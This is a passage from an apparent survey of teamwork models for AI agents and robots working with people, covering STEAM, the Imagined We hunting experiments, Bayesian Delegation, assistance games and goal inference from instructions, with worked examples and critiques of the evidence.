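| Waypoint reached, poor visibility | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Enemy tank on route, clear weather | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Yes |

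In clear weather the others have probably seen the tank too, but the pilot should still mention it because the consequences would be serious if they hadn't.

Sometimes the agent isn't sure that the news should stop the team at all. If δ is the probability that it should, and C_n is the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the tank threatens the route, and the penalty for a false alarm is 10. The left side is 5 and the right side is 7, so the pilot should not call off the flight plan. STEAM also has a milder message for such cases that warns of a possible threat without telling the team to stop.

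Tambe argues that this selectivity is compatible with the joint persistent goal, which commits partners to reaching mutual belief but doesn't require a message every time. That is clearly right when the partners have all seen the same thing. In the first row of the table, though, there is still a one in ten chance that a teammate doesn't know. The silent pilot accepts a small risk of breaking the duty to inform because sending the message would do more harm on average.

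### What the tests of STEAM found

Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team on six variants of an attack mission, with changes such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for sending messages. The balanced team used the message rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team communicated only when the penalty for silence was high.

The balanced and cautious teams both completed all six missions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The balanced team sent more messages when visibility was poor and fewer when sending them had greater drawbacks. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position or was stranded once it arrived.

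In a second set of tests, with transport helicopters and their escorts, the reckless team completed the standard mission with only one or two messages. The balanced team sent far more, so some of its messages were unnecessary. But only the balanced team coped when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point.

These comparisons vary only how much the agents communicate. All three teams ran on STEAM, so the results support the message rule but do not show that explicit joint goals work better than other designs. The evidence that they do comes from a comparison with the older helicopter program. STEAM dealt with all nine of the older program's failures that Tambe lists, but Tambe already knew about them, so this is a weaker test than new problems would have been. Military experts, who set the missions, also gave the helicopter teams favourable evaluations in about ten exercises.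 The teammates in these tests were all programs running the same rules.

### Robots that make commitments to people

Human-robot researchers kept the theory but changed how partners communicate. *Robots that Work in Collaboration with People* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) describes Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot that presses buttons with a person. Leonardo stores each task as a tree of smaller tasks with their own goals. If the goal is for a button to be on, the robot first checks whether the button is already on, and tries again if a press fails.

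Leonardo cannot speak, so it communicates with gestures. When a person says "let's do" a task it knows, the robot looks at the buttons to show it has understood, then points to itself to offer to take the first step. If it can't reach a button, it looks from the button to the person and holds out its arms for help. It nods when it considers a step finished. If the person presses one button while the robot is pressing another, it glances at the change and nods so the person knows it has noticed. The nod and the request for help serve the same purpose as STEAM's broadcasts.

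Hoffman and Breazeal give a sample transcript of these exchanges but report no comparison with a robot that lacks the gestures. Their account shows that a robot can carry out the rules with a person, but it doesn't show that people work better with the robot as a result.

Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a museum from 2002 to 2005, shows how commitments can drop out of use once a task begins. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) reports that Rackham recorded its decision to guide the visitor, its belief that the visitor knew this, and the visitor's agreement. It used these records mostly when setting up the tour and hardly at all during it. Yet its developers found that to keep visitors interested, the robot had to keep checking that they were there and show that it knew where they were.

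Fernandez Castro and colleagues propose managing commitments throughout the tour, though they had not yet built the system. The robot would store the expectations that the visitor follows it and that it adapts to the visitor's speed. It would signal both and monitor whether the visitor was following. If the visitor wandered off, it would stop, look back and wait, then approach and ask whether everything was all right. If the visitor called "Wait for me!", the robot would apologise and slow down.

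Fernandez Castro and colleagues call such expectations *normative* because the partner is entitled to object if they aren't met, as Marta can when José stops walking. A robot that only predicted its visitor's movements could respond to a wrong prediction by revising it and carrying on, but a stored commitment gives the robot a reason to turn back.

### Limits with human partners

General rules for teamwork are only a small part of what designers have to write. Each pilot in the attack missions had 1,575 rules, about four fifths of which concerned helicopters and missions. STEAM still saved work. When experts wanted the company to evade enemy vehicles, the developers added only one stopping condition and the evasive manoeuvres, because the existing rules handled the coordination. But an event that matches no stopping condition triggers no message, however important it is. Leonardo likewise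 just shrugs when given an unfamiliar task.

How useful the rules are also depends on what an agent can perceive. All 283 rules carried over to the transport missions, but only 110 carried over to a team of simulated football players. The players could not reliably tell when a teammate had failed, for example in making a pass, so the repair rules were of little use.

Stored goals can be consistent and still lead to unreasonable plans. Van Zee and colleagues let an agent assume that an action's preconditions hold unless it believes they don't. In their example, a household robot named Bobby intends to buy food and, later, cleaning equipment, but has money for only one. If Bobby could rob a bank in between, the two intentions would be consistent, and it could follow from the database that Bobby will rob one. A designer has to rule out such plans separately.

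Mutual belief raises a different problem when messages can get lost. If the AI tells Ana that the onions have run out, it needs to know that she heard. She can confirm, but then she needs to know that her confirmation arrived, and so on, so no fixed number of messages can establish mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that mutual belief is always attainable. STEAM's leader repeats a message that gets no reply, which helps in practice, but Tambe leaves the general problem for future work.

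A public event would avoid the chain, but an event is not necessarily public just because teammates are in the same room. STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place see the same things, but Ana may be standing beside the AI and looking the other way. If the AI set τ low because she was nearby, it would fail to tell her something she needed to know.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues note that people can also commit themselves without saying so, through implicit signals or repetition. If the AI has fetched the dish for the last five soups, Ana may reasonably count on it to fetch the dish for the next one. A program that records a commitment only after a request and a confirmation would have nothing stored, so nothing would prompt it to warn her before doing something else.

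The reverse case is just as awkward. Under a joint persistent goal, an agent can reasonably keep working because its partner will say when the goal is finished. But Ana has never learned this rule, and she may decide that the soup isn't worth making and start cleaning up without telling the AI. If the AI waits for an announcement, it will keep carrying onions.

### Bringing the rules back for language models

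Language models might remove some of the need to write these rules by hand, since they can interpret requests that no designer anticipated. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that agents built on language models still need the explicit goals and commitments of the older systems. In one example, one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. If the only available return flight leaves a day later than planned, the hotel agent has to extend the stay, perhaps by changing hotels, and someone has to explain this to the traveller or ask permission. Agents without a shared model of how their tasks depend on each other may miss one of these steps.

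Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a conventional agent and giving a language model specific tasks within it. The agent would hold the goal and check the result. In one of their examples, a system has to arrange a meeting with someone who turns out to be busy, and books one with somebody else instead. An explicit record of whom the user wanted to meet would let the agent reject that result.

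They also recommend message formats with fixed meanings, which earlier researchers developed for communication between programs. Suppose you want to know when a visitor will arrive so that you can avoid them. Your assistant program should ask the host's assistant only whether it already has the arrival time. If asked to find out, the host's assistant might contact the visitor and mention your request. These two requests are easy to confuse in ordinary language, but a formal language can keep them distinct.

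The paper argues for a direction of research and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether a commitment record would make a language model a better partner. The record would also depend on how the model interprets what people say. If Ana says "I can get the onions", she may be promising to fetch them or only offering. If the model mistakes an offer for a promise, the rules will enforce a commitment that nobody made. If she walks towards the dispenser without speaking, the model must infer her goal from her movements.

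## Inferring the team's goal from what everyone does

In the Imagined We model, agents infer a joint goal from movements alone. Each hunter in a simulated hunt watches all the hunters, including itself, and estimates which goal would best explain their movements if a single mind controlled the team. This mind is only imagined, but the team has a joint goal in practice once all the hunters imagine a mind with the same goal.

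Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, based the model on Gilbert's idea that committed partners act as far as possible like a single agent. They tested it in a computer game in which three hunters chase prey across an open field. All three gain a point whenever any of them touches a prey. The prey are faster than the hunters, so the hunters must work together, and they do best by chasing one prey at a time. Every prey is worth the same and the players cannot talk, so the hard part is choosing the same one and staying with it. A preliminary version of the model from 2020 had only two hunters, and its developers did not compare it with people or another model.

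### The Imagined We algorithm

Each hunter keeps a belief about the team's goal, in the form of a probability for every prey. With two prey, A and B, the belief might start at 0.5 for each. At every time step the hunter does the following:

1. It samples a goal, drawing one prey at random according to its current belief. If the belief in A is 0.75, it draws A three times out of four.
2. It plans a joint action, working out how all three hunters should move to catch that prey.
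3. It takes its own part in the plan and expects the others to take theirs.
4. It observes what all three hunters actually did.
5. It updates its belief, then returns to the first step.

The update uses Bayes' rule. Let g be a possible goal, s the state of the game and a the joint action that the hunter has just observed. Then

new P(g) = P(a | s, g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) × P(g′)

Here P(g) is the belief before the observation, and P(a | s, g) is the probability that a team pursuing g would have moved this way. The sum runs over every possible goal g′, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The planner from the second step supplies P(a | s, g), so a hunter uses the same component to decide how to move and to interpret how the others moved.

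The hunter samples a single prey to pursue, even though it has probabilities for all of them. Gong, Tang and colleagues connect this step to the exclusiveness of intentions in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, a workshop version of the study. Someone who intends to catch prey A has set prey B aside for now. A hunter that followed an average of the two plans might run between A and B and catch neither.

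### Three hunters and two prey

Suppose the hunters begin with a belief of 0.5 in each prey, and the movements they see at each step have a probability of 0.6 if the team is after A and 0.2 if it is after B. After one observation, the belief in A is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

After a second observation, the probability of A is (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.9. If all three hunters assign the same probability p to A and sample independently, they all draw the same prey with probability p³ + (1 − p)³.

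| Observations | Belief in A | Chance that all three draw the same prey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The hunters' agreement lags behind their beliefs because they all have to draw the same prey. Even when each is 90 percent sure of A, they fail to agree at about one step in four.

The hunters' own random draws can provide the early evidence. Suppose that each hunter's move has probability 0.6 under the goal it has drawn and 0.2 under the other, and that the moves are independent once the goal is fixed. If two hunters draw A and one draws B, the joint action has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072 under A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 under B, which is the same three-to-one ratio as before. The hunter that drew B sees this evidence too, so its belief also shifts towards A. If all three had drawn A, the ratio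 would have been 27 to 1, and the belief in A would have risen from 0.5 to 0.96 in one step.

An accidental majority therefore tends to grow, though it can still reverse early on. At a belief of 0.75 in A, there is a 16 percent chance that at least two hunters will draw B at the next step. At 0.99, that chance is below 0.1 percent. The team ends up with a stable goal that arose by chance and that nobody proposed.

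Some observations carry almost no information about the team's goal. If prey A and B are running side by side, a hunter chasing either one moves in much the same way, so the belief hardly changes until they separate.

### When one partner changes course

When two partners disagree, neither side has a majority, so the model revises its estimate of the joint goal more slowly. Suppose Ana and an AI partner are both carrying onions to the left pot, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to this being the joint goal. Ana then starts heading steadily for the right pot. As before, each cook's move has a probability of 0.6 under the goal it fits and 0.2 under the other.

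In nine steps out of ten, the AI samples the left pot and keeps moving toward it. Its move supports the left pot as strongly as Ana's supports the right, so the joint action has a probability of 0.12 under both goals and the belief in the left pot stays at 0.9. In one step out of ten, the AI samples the right pot. Both cooks then move right, which favors the right pot nine to one, and the belief in the left pot drops to 0.5. It takes ten steps on average for the AI to first sample the right pot.

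An AI that ignored its own moves and inferred only Ana's goal would update faster. Its belief that she is heading left would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25 over three of her steps. The Imagined We agent updates more slowly because it counts its own behaviour as evidence of the team's goal. This is helpful if Ana is only stepping around a spill, but irritating if the right pot really is quicker.

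The delay looks a little like commitment but lacks most of what Gilbert and Levesque and colleagues mean by the word. The algorithm doesn't prompt the AI to ask Ana why she turned, or to warn her when it changes direction itself. If one hunter deserts, the others only become less sure what "we" are doing. Tang and colleagues also assume that everyone is cooperating. If Ana gives up on the soup and goes to wash dishes, the AI has to interpret her movements as aimed at one of the two pots, because it doesn't consider that there may be no joint goal.

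### People, Imagined We and reward sharing

Tang and colleagues recruited 33 students to play in 11 teams of three. Each student watched a separate monitor and steered a hunter with an Xbox controller. There were 20 trials each with 1, 2 and 4 prey. The researchers then ran the same game with teams of Imagined We hunters and with teams trained by reward sharing.

The reward-sharing hunters learned with an algorithm called MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. As Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, explains, each hunter has two neural networks. An actor chooses the hunter's move from what that hunter observes. A critic estimates future reward from what every hunter observes and does. During training, the critic learns to match the target

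y = r + γQ(o′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(o′, a′) is the estimated future reward for the next observations and actions. The actor learns to choose moves that the critic rates highly. After training, each hunter uses only its actor.

The Imagined We hunters' planner was trained with a single prey, using the same algorithm as the reward-sharing hunters, so the two kinds of team were identical in the one-prey condition. For two and four prey, Tang and colleagues trained new reward-sharing hunters, while the Imagined We hunters kept the one-prey planner and also inferred which prey to chase.

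| Measure | People | Imagined We | Reward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as prey increase | Higher with 4 than with 1 or 2 | No reliable change | Falls from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 |
| Share of reward from long touches | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Spread of touches across 2 prey | Middle | Narrowest | Widest |
| Spread of touches across 4 prey | Similar to Imagined We | Similar to people | Narrowest |

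Only the reward-sharing teams did worse with more prey, even though they had trained with that many. The number of prey explained 86 percent of the variation in their reward, compared with 31 percent for people (whose scores went up) and 7 percent for Imagined We. The effect on Imagined We was not statistically significant (p = 0.331), though a comparison this small could have missed a modest change.

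Zhao describes each reward-sharing hunter as turning to the prey closest to it, so three hunters near different prey split up. Their shared reward makes agreement valuable, but chasing prey A earns a high reward only if the others also chase it, much as in the climbing game. Free riding cannot explain the drop, because these hunters faced no penalty for moving.

People did better than Imagined We when there were four prey. Tang and colleagues suggest that people were more flexible. When two hunters already had one prey under control, the third may have gone after another. The Imagined We hunters always treat all three hunters as one group with one target, so they cannot plan to split up in this way.

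People also kept hold of prey for longer. Tang and colleagues classed a touch as low quality if it lasted one time step and high quality if it lasted three or more, because a long touch suggests that the hunters had cornered the prey. People earned the largest share of their reward from high-quality touches. The researchers see this as a possible sign of an unspoken agreement about what counts as a good hunt, since nobody had told the players to aim for long touches. But in the workshop version, every frame in which a hunter is close enough to a prey counts as a touch, so cornering a prey also earns more points, and the long touches may just reflect skilful play.

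### A puzzle about who touched what

To see how far each team concentrated on one target, Tang and colleagues calculated the *entropy* of its touches. If pᵢ is the share of touches that landed on prey i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if every touch lands on the same prey. If touches are spread evenly, it is 1 for two prey and 2 for four. The published data for a later study of the game, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), include an example trial in which the hunters touched four prey 118, 3, 5 and 2 times. The entropy for that trial is about 0.51, which fits the catches, since all 15 were of the first prey.

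With two prey, the entropies in the 2022 study fit the idea of joint commitment. The reward-sharing teams spread their touches most widely, the Imagined We teams least, and people were in between. With four prey, the condition where the reward-sharing teams performed worst, they had the lowest entropy, so by this measure they were the most focused even though they had no shared goal. People and the Imagined We teams did not differ significantly in that condition (p = 0.24).

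In their discussion, Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the reward-sharing model as much less consistent in its goals, but their result supports this only in the two-prey condition. Zhao's thesis states that people and Imagined We had higher entropy than reward sharing in both conditions, which contradicts the paper's statistics for the two-prey condition.

The measure itself may be responsible. A team that touches a prey only once in a trial has an entropy of 0, however scattered its hunters were, and the reward-sharing teams touched few prey when there were four. Entropy also doesn't account for timing. Three hunters who corner A together and then corner B together get the same value as a team that splits its efforts throughout. A more direct test would estimate which prey each hunter is chasing at every moment and count how often all three are chasing the same one.

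### From recordings to live partners

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models would fit into a human team. In the recorded games, they replaced one person with a model hunter, while the other two people and the prey repeated their recorded movements exactly. They then compared which prey the new and original teams touched, using cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions match more closely.

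Imagined We matched the original teams much better than reward sharing did (Cohen's d was 7.67 with two prey and 16.65 with four). But the test used recordings, so neither the two remaining people nor the prey could react to the program. The people had already settled on a prey with a human partner, and the prey were still running from three people, including the one the program had replaced. A hunter could do well here by following what the others were visibly chasing. The test does not cover cases where a person and a program each wait for the other to choose, or where the program's choice draws the person away from a good one.

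In the 2025 study, people played live with the models. In the first of three experiments, the researchers again varied the number of prey and also varied their speed. People and Imagined We maintained their performance throughout, but the reward-sharing hunters did not.

In the second, human observers judged how much each hunter contributed to a catch. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and Imagined We teams, including hunters far from the prey. A hunter can help from a distance by blocking an escape route, which a count of touches would miss. The ratings are evidence that the team's movements looked cooperative, but they are weaker evidence of the cause, since observers would probably credit any three hunters that closed in on the same prey from different sides.

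The third experiment is the most relevant to human-AI coordination. Mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed much like all-human teams, and people experienced the teamwork similarly. Performance and experience both got worse as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of the team. Experience was therefore better when performance was better, unlike in the earlier Hanabi results, where people disliked one partner even though it scored as well as the other.

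In a demonstration with four prey for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, an Imagined We hunter first follows the prey that one of its two human partners is chasing. When the other person joins in and the team is about to agree, the program switches to a different prey, but it later comes back. One would expect occasional switches like this from a hunter that samples its goal again at every step.

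In another demonstration, two people chase the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter goes after a different one. One of the people gives up on the shared target, and all three end up on different prey. This is only one game, but it suggests that an unresponsive program can fail to contribute and also disrupt coordination between the people around it. Ana likewise stopped passing onions after the AI had ignored enough of them.

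### Is it the "we" that helps?

These experiments make a good case for Imagined We hunters as partners in this game, but a weaker case that the *we* explains their success. The Imagined We hunters' planner also learned to hunt from a shared reward. The experiments compare a planner trained on one prey, plus goal inference, to a policy that has to handle all the prey at once.

Adding that layer changes several things at once. The hunter attends to one target when it plans its moves, and it tends to stick with that target because its belief carries over from one step to the next. It also learns from its partners' movements, attributes the whole team's movements to one imagined agent, and avoids the harder problem of training with several prey. Any of these changes could help explain why its score held up with four prey.

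*Ablations*, versions of a system with one component removed or replaced, could distinguish between these explanations. The 2022 study did not include any of the following ablations, all of which would use the one-prey planner.

| How each hunter chooses its target | What it would mean if the team did as well as Imagined We |
|---|---|
| Chases the nearest prey | Planning for one prey at a time is enough |
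| Picks a prey at random and keeps it | Persistence is enough, even without agreement |
| Keeps a prey that the program has picked for all three | Agreement is enough, however the team reaches it |
| Infers each partner's goal separately and joins the majority | Reading partners is enough, without an imagined "we" |

Random choice would probably fail, since three hunters who each pick one of four prey all pick the same one only 1 time in 16. Assigning the prey would show how much of the remaining gap comes from agreement. It would also give an upper limit for the benefit of inference when three hunters always stay together, because hunters with an assigned prey would agree from the start.

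The majority rule is the closest competitor to Imagined We, and the worked example suggests that the two would often lead to the same choice in a team of three. They would differ when a hunter's partners are chasing different prey. A majority-rule hunter would count only its partners' movements and stay at 0.5. An Imagined We hunter that had started towards A would also count its own move and go to 0.75, and so would its partners if they used the same model. Comparing the two in these situations would fairly test whether imagining a "we" adds something to inferring what each partner wants.

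Another comparison would be to give the reward-sharing hunters a memory of earlier moves, or a random signal that all three can see and could learn to use for choosing a prey. If either change restored their performance, the original failure would have more to do with missing information than with the lack of a joint goal.

There is some reason to expect better training to help. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui and colleagues gave agents only the ability to link events with rewards, which many animals have. The agents still learned to hunt together when prey was difficult to catch alone and they shared the food afterwards. This supports Downes and colleagues' view that joint action does not require complex cognition. It does not settle whether such agents could also coordinate when there are several equally good prey and they need to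 choose a target as well as surround it.

### Inferring who is doing what

Partners in a kitchen often agree on the goal but still have to divide the work. Ana and the AI may both want to serve the soup in the left pot, and both reach for the same dish. *Bayesian Delegation*, a model that Wu and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this problem. As Gong and colleagues describe it, each agent in a cooking game infers which subtask the others are working on and decides whether to help or do something else. When agents work on the same subtask, they plan as though one controller were directing them, much as in Imagined We. However, the overall goal is fixed, so the model does not choose among several equally good goals.

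A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. A soup is cooking, and two subtasks remain: fetching a dish for it and fetching an onion for the next one. The AI considers every way of assigning the two cooks to these subtasks, and gives a lower starting probability to the two assignments in which both cooks do the same thing. One cook, Ana, takes two steps towards the dishes. Each step has a probability of 0.6 if she is fetching a dish and 0.2 if she is fetching an onion.

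| Ana | AI | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | Onion | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Onion | Dish | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Dish | Dish | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Onion | Onion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The AI is now 90 percent sure that Ana is getting the dish, so it should fetch the onion. The Imagined We hunters would have headed the same way as their partner, which works for cornering fast prey but not for fetching a dish, since one cook can do that alone.

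Tang and colleagues name flexible task assignment as the next step for their model, and people's higher scores with four prey suggest that it would be useful. But combining the two kinds of inference gives a hunter many more possibilities to compare. It has four if it considers only which prey the whole team is chasing, but 4³ = 64 if it considers every assignment of three hunters to four prey.

Considering more possibilities also makes a chance split look deliberate. In the earlier case, two hunters draw A and one draws B by chance. If the only options are "everyone on A" and "everyone on B", the evidence favours A by three to one, and the hunter who drew B switches to A. If "two on A and this one on B" is also an option, the same movements have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 under it, three times as high as under "everyone on A". The hunters would then tend to treat the split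 as planned and stay apart.

A designer could counter this by giving teams that stay together a higher starting probability, which should be high for a team chasing fast prey and low for one working in a kitchen with several jobs to do. When Ana walks away from the AI, she may be doing a different part of the same plan or she may disagree about the plan, and her first few steps could look the same either way.

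## Inferring what the person wants and what they expect of the AI

The Imagined We hunters can chase any prey as long as they all chase the same one. An AI doesn't have that choice when the goal is its partner's. If Ana has already decided which soup she wants, an AI that settles on a different one is wrong. The AI has to find out what she wants, while she tries to work out what it is doing and how far she can rely on it.

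### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the AI's side of this problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what earns it. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the full definition:

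⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ mean the same as in the cooperative Markov game, and A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the robot. The new element is Θ, the set of objectives that the human might have. The human knows the real objective θ, and the reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on it. P₀ is the probability of each combination of starting state and objective, so it includes everything the robot assumes about the human's goal before the game begins.

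The robot can earn reward reliably only if it learns θ, so asking or watching before acting is often worthwhile. Suppose a pot already holds two onions, and Ana wants to add either a third onion or a tomato, which the AI considers equally likely. Fetching the right ingredient saves 10 steps of work, and fetching the wrong one wastes 10. The AI could ask Ana, which takes 2 steps, or watch her for one step, after which it would guess correctly three times out of four.

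| What the AI does | Steps saved on average |
|---|---|
| Fetches one at random | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 |
| Watches for a step, then fetches | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Asks, then fetches | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The AI should ask. But if Ana is squeezing past the stove with a full dish and answering would take 7 steps, asking saves only 3, so the AI should wait and watch. If it is already 95 percent sure, fetching straight away saves 9 steps on average, and a question would be a nuisance. These cases don't need separate rules because they all follow from the shared reward and the AI's uncertainty about it. The same uncertainty can give an AI a reason to let a person switch it off.

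Ana also has a reason to change her behaviour. Suppose there are two pots at the far end of the kitchen, and the AI is holding an onion that it could take to either. Ana's shortest paths to the two pots both start straight ahead, so if she walks as she would alone, the AI can't tell which pot she wants until she is nearly there. If she wants the left pot, veering left at once might add a step to her path but save the AI several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as one would alone is not optimal in these games, and that the best joint policies can include teaching by the human and active learning by the robot.

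### From ten possible goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Finding those policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game can be treated as a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. That agent has to choose the robot's action and a rule for what the human would do under each possible objective. With the six actions of Overcooked and ten objectives, there are 6¹⁰ such rules, or about 60 million, to consider at every step.

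*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids most of this computation by using the fact that the human has full information. A planner can then work out the human's action for each objective separately, which in this case means ten choices among six actions. The method also lets the designer replace the assumption that the human is perfectly rational with a more realistic one. It made larger games solvable, and in those games the human taught the robot through her actions, and the robot did better for her by interpreting them as teaching.

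Ten objectives would still be very few for a real assistant. Many researchers have instead studied one part of the problem, either how to learn preferences or how to coordinate when the goal is known. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agents, for example, did not have to infer their partner's goal of making soup.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles both at once in a building game based on Minecraft. A person has a house in mind, and the assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list with a probability for each. But houses have structure, so a few blocks of one wall are good evidence of where the next blocks belong.

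The algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward, and the search uses these predictions to plan. When paired with a fixed model of a human builder, it produced better assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy without searching ahead. Searching while building made almost no difference to the finished assistant's performance, so the network seems to have learned most of what search provides during training.

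In the human study, participants completed their building tasks with significantly fewer actions when this assistant helped them. This is better evidence of help than a team score because it measures the person's own work.

### Instructions as evidence about a plan

People usually tell an assistant something about what they want, but often not enough. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) gives the example of a player who asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when three of the keys are red. An assistant that takes the request literally might bring any of the three.

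The paper's algorithm, CLIPS, assumes that the player has planned for both partners and is describing part of that plan. It works as follows:

1. It considers the goals the player might have and the joint plans that would achieve each one.
2. It calculates how probable the player's actions and words would be under each plan.
3. It updates its beliefs about the goal and the plan with Bayes' rule.
4. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, given everything it still considers possible.

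If g is a goal, π a joint plan, a the player's actions and u the instruction, the update has the form

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × P(a | π) × P(u | π)

The player's words and movements each provide information that the other lacks. Suppose the three red keys are equally likely at first, and the player is walking towards a door that only key 2 opens. If this walk is eight times as probable under a plan that uses key 2 as under a plan that uses either of the others, the probability of key 2 rises to 8/10. Without the words, the walk might not have shown that the player wanted help with a key at all.

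CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and helped more than literal instruction following, a version of CLIPS without language, and the language model GPT-4V. Its judgements were also close to those of human raters. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models. But the assumption behind CLIPS would be useful with any of them, because it turns a request into evidence about what each partner is supposed to do. In Grosz and Kraus's terms, the player intends to open the door and intends that the assistant bring the key.

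Sometimes a single word is enough to tell a partner what someone wants. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li et al., 2021) extends the Imagined We to signals that could mean several things. In its game, only the signaller knows which of several coloured shapes is the target. The pair earn 8 points if either reaches it and lose 1 point per step. The signaller can walk to the target, give up, or name one colour or shape without losing points.

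Suppose Ana says "red" when there are two red shapes. One is 2 steps from her and 6 from the AI, and the other is 7 steps from her and 3 from the AI. If she wanted the near one, she could fetch it herself for 8 − 2 = 6 points, whereas sending the AI would earn only 2. For the other shape, fetching it herself would earn 1 point and sending the AI would earn 5. Her request therefore makes sense only if she wants the shape nearer the AI. The value of a signal depends on what the partner is likely to do after hearing it:

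value of signal = Σ P(a | signal) × U(a, goal)

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions a, and U is the points an action would earn given the real goal.

Stacy and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones in simulations, counting only the trials in which asking for help was the best choice. With nine shapes, the Imagined We pairs earned 71.5 percent of the best possible score. A model that worked out who should fetch what, but chose at random among truthful words, earned 19.4 percent because the receiver often misunderstood. The other model accounted for why the speaker would pick a certain word but not for who was better placed to act, and it earned 3.7 percent, mostly because its signallers gave up.

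No people took part in these simulations, but some evidence suggests that people reason this way from an early age. Stacy and colleagues cite an experiment in which toddlers heard an adult ask for one of two identical objects, one near the adult and one farther away. The toddlers more often fetched the far one when the adult's hands were free, as if they assumed the adult could pick up the near one without help.

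A partner can also describe several steps at once. IntentMCTS is a planning algorithm for a game in which partners take turns, may make several moves per turn, and don't have complete knowledge of their surroundings. When a partner communicates their next few intended moves, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward for actions that fit this plan. The agent therefore favours the partner's plan but can depart from it if its own beliefs about the surroundings suggest that the plan won't work. In a user study, the success rate with IntentMCTS was 18.52 percent higher than with a simple rule-based partner. It was 5.56 percent higher than with an earlier method that used only one step of intent, which is the better measure of what the extra steps add.

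### What the person thinks the AI is doing

Ana also makes inferences about the AI, and an AI that ignores this can make a bad plan even if it knows exactly what she wants. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, illustrate this with a fire in the middle of a map. A person and an AI need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put it out. Each can bring one, and they can see each other move but cannot talk.

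The hydrant is the tool closest to the person. If the AI expects the person to take it no matter what the AI does, the AI will make the long trip to the extinguisher. The partners then need 12 and 8 steps, so the fire goes out after 12. But if the AI heads for the hydrant instead, the person can see where it is going and fetch the extinguisher. The partners then need 9 and 7 steps, so the fire goes out after 9. This faster plan works only if the person can tell from the AI's first few moves that it is going for the hydrant.

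To predict that conclusion, Yu and colleagues model the person as updating a belief B about the AI's goal g:

B(g | what the AI has done) ∝ λ(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

λ(g) is how likely the person thought each goal was beforehand. The product multiplies together the probabilities of the AI's actions so far if it had goal g. This is the same calculation that other systems use to infer a person's goal, turned around. The policy π is what the person *expects* someone with that goal to do, and Yu and colleagues learn it from recordings of how people actually move.

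Their main experiments use an 8-by-8 grid in which each player can reach their own star or their own triangle. The pair scores only if both players reach the same kind of shape without colliding. The data for the model of human movement came from 190 people, who each played 30 games and were told which goal to head for. The learned model predicted 79 percent of their moves in the test data, compared with 45 percent when they were assumed to take the shortest path.

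In the next experiment, 300 people watched short recordings of players and guessed their goals. When the players were not trying to be clear, people were right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yu and colleagues then trained players with a bonus for moves that let the belief model infer their goal. People guessed these players' goals more accurately, and did best when the bonus came from the model based on real human movement.

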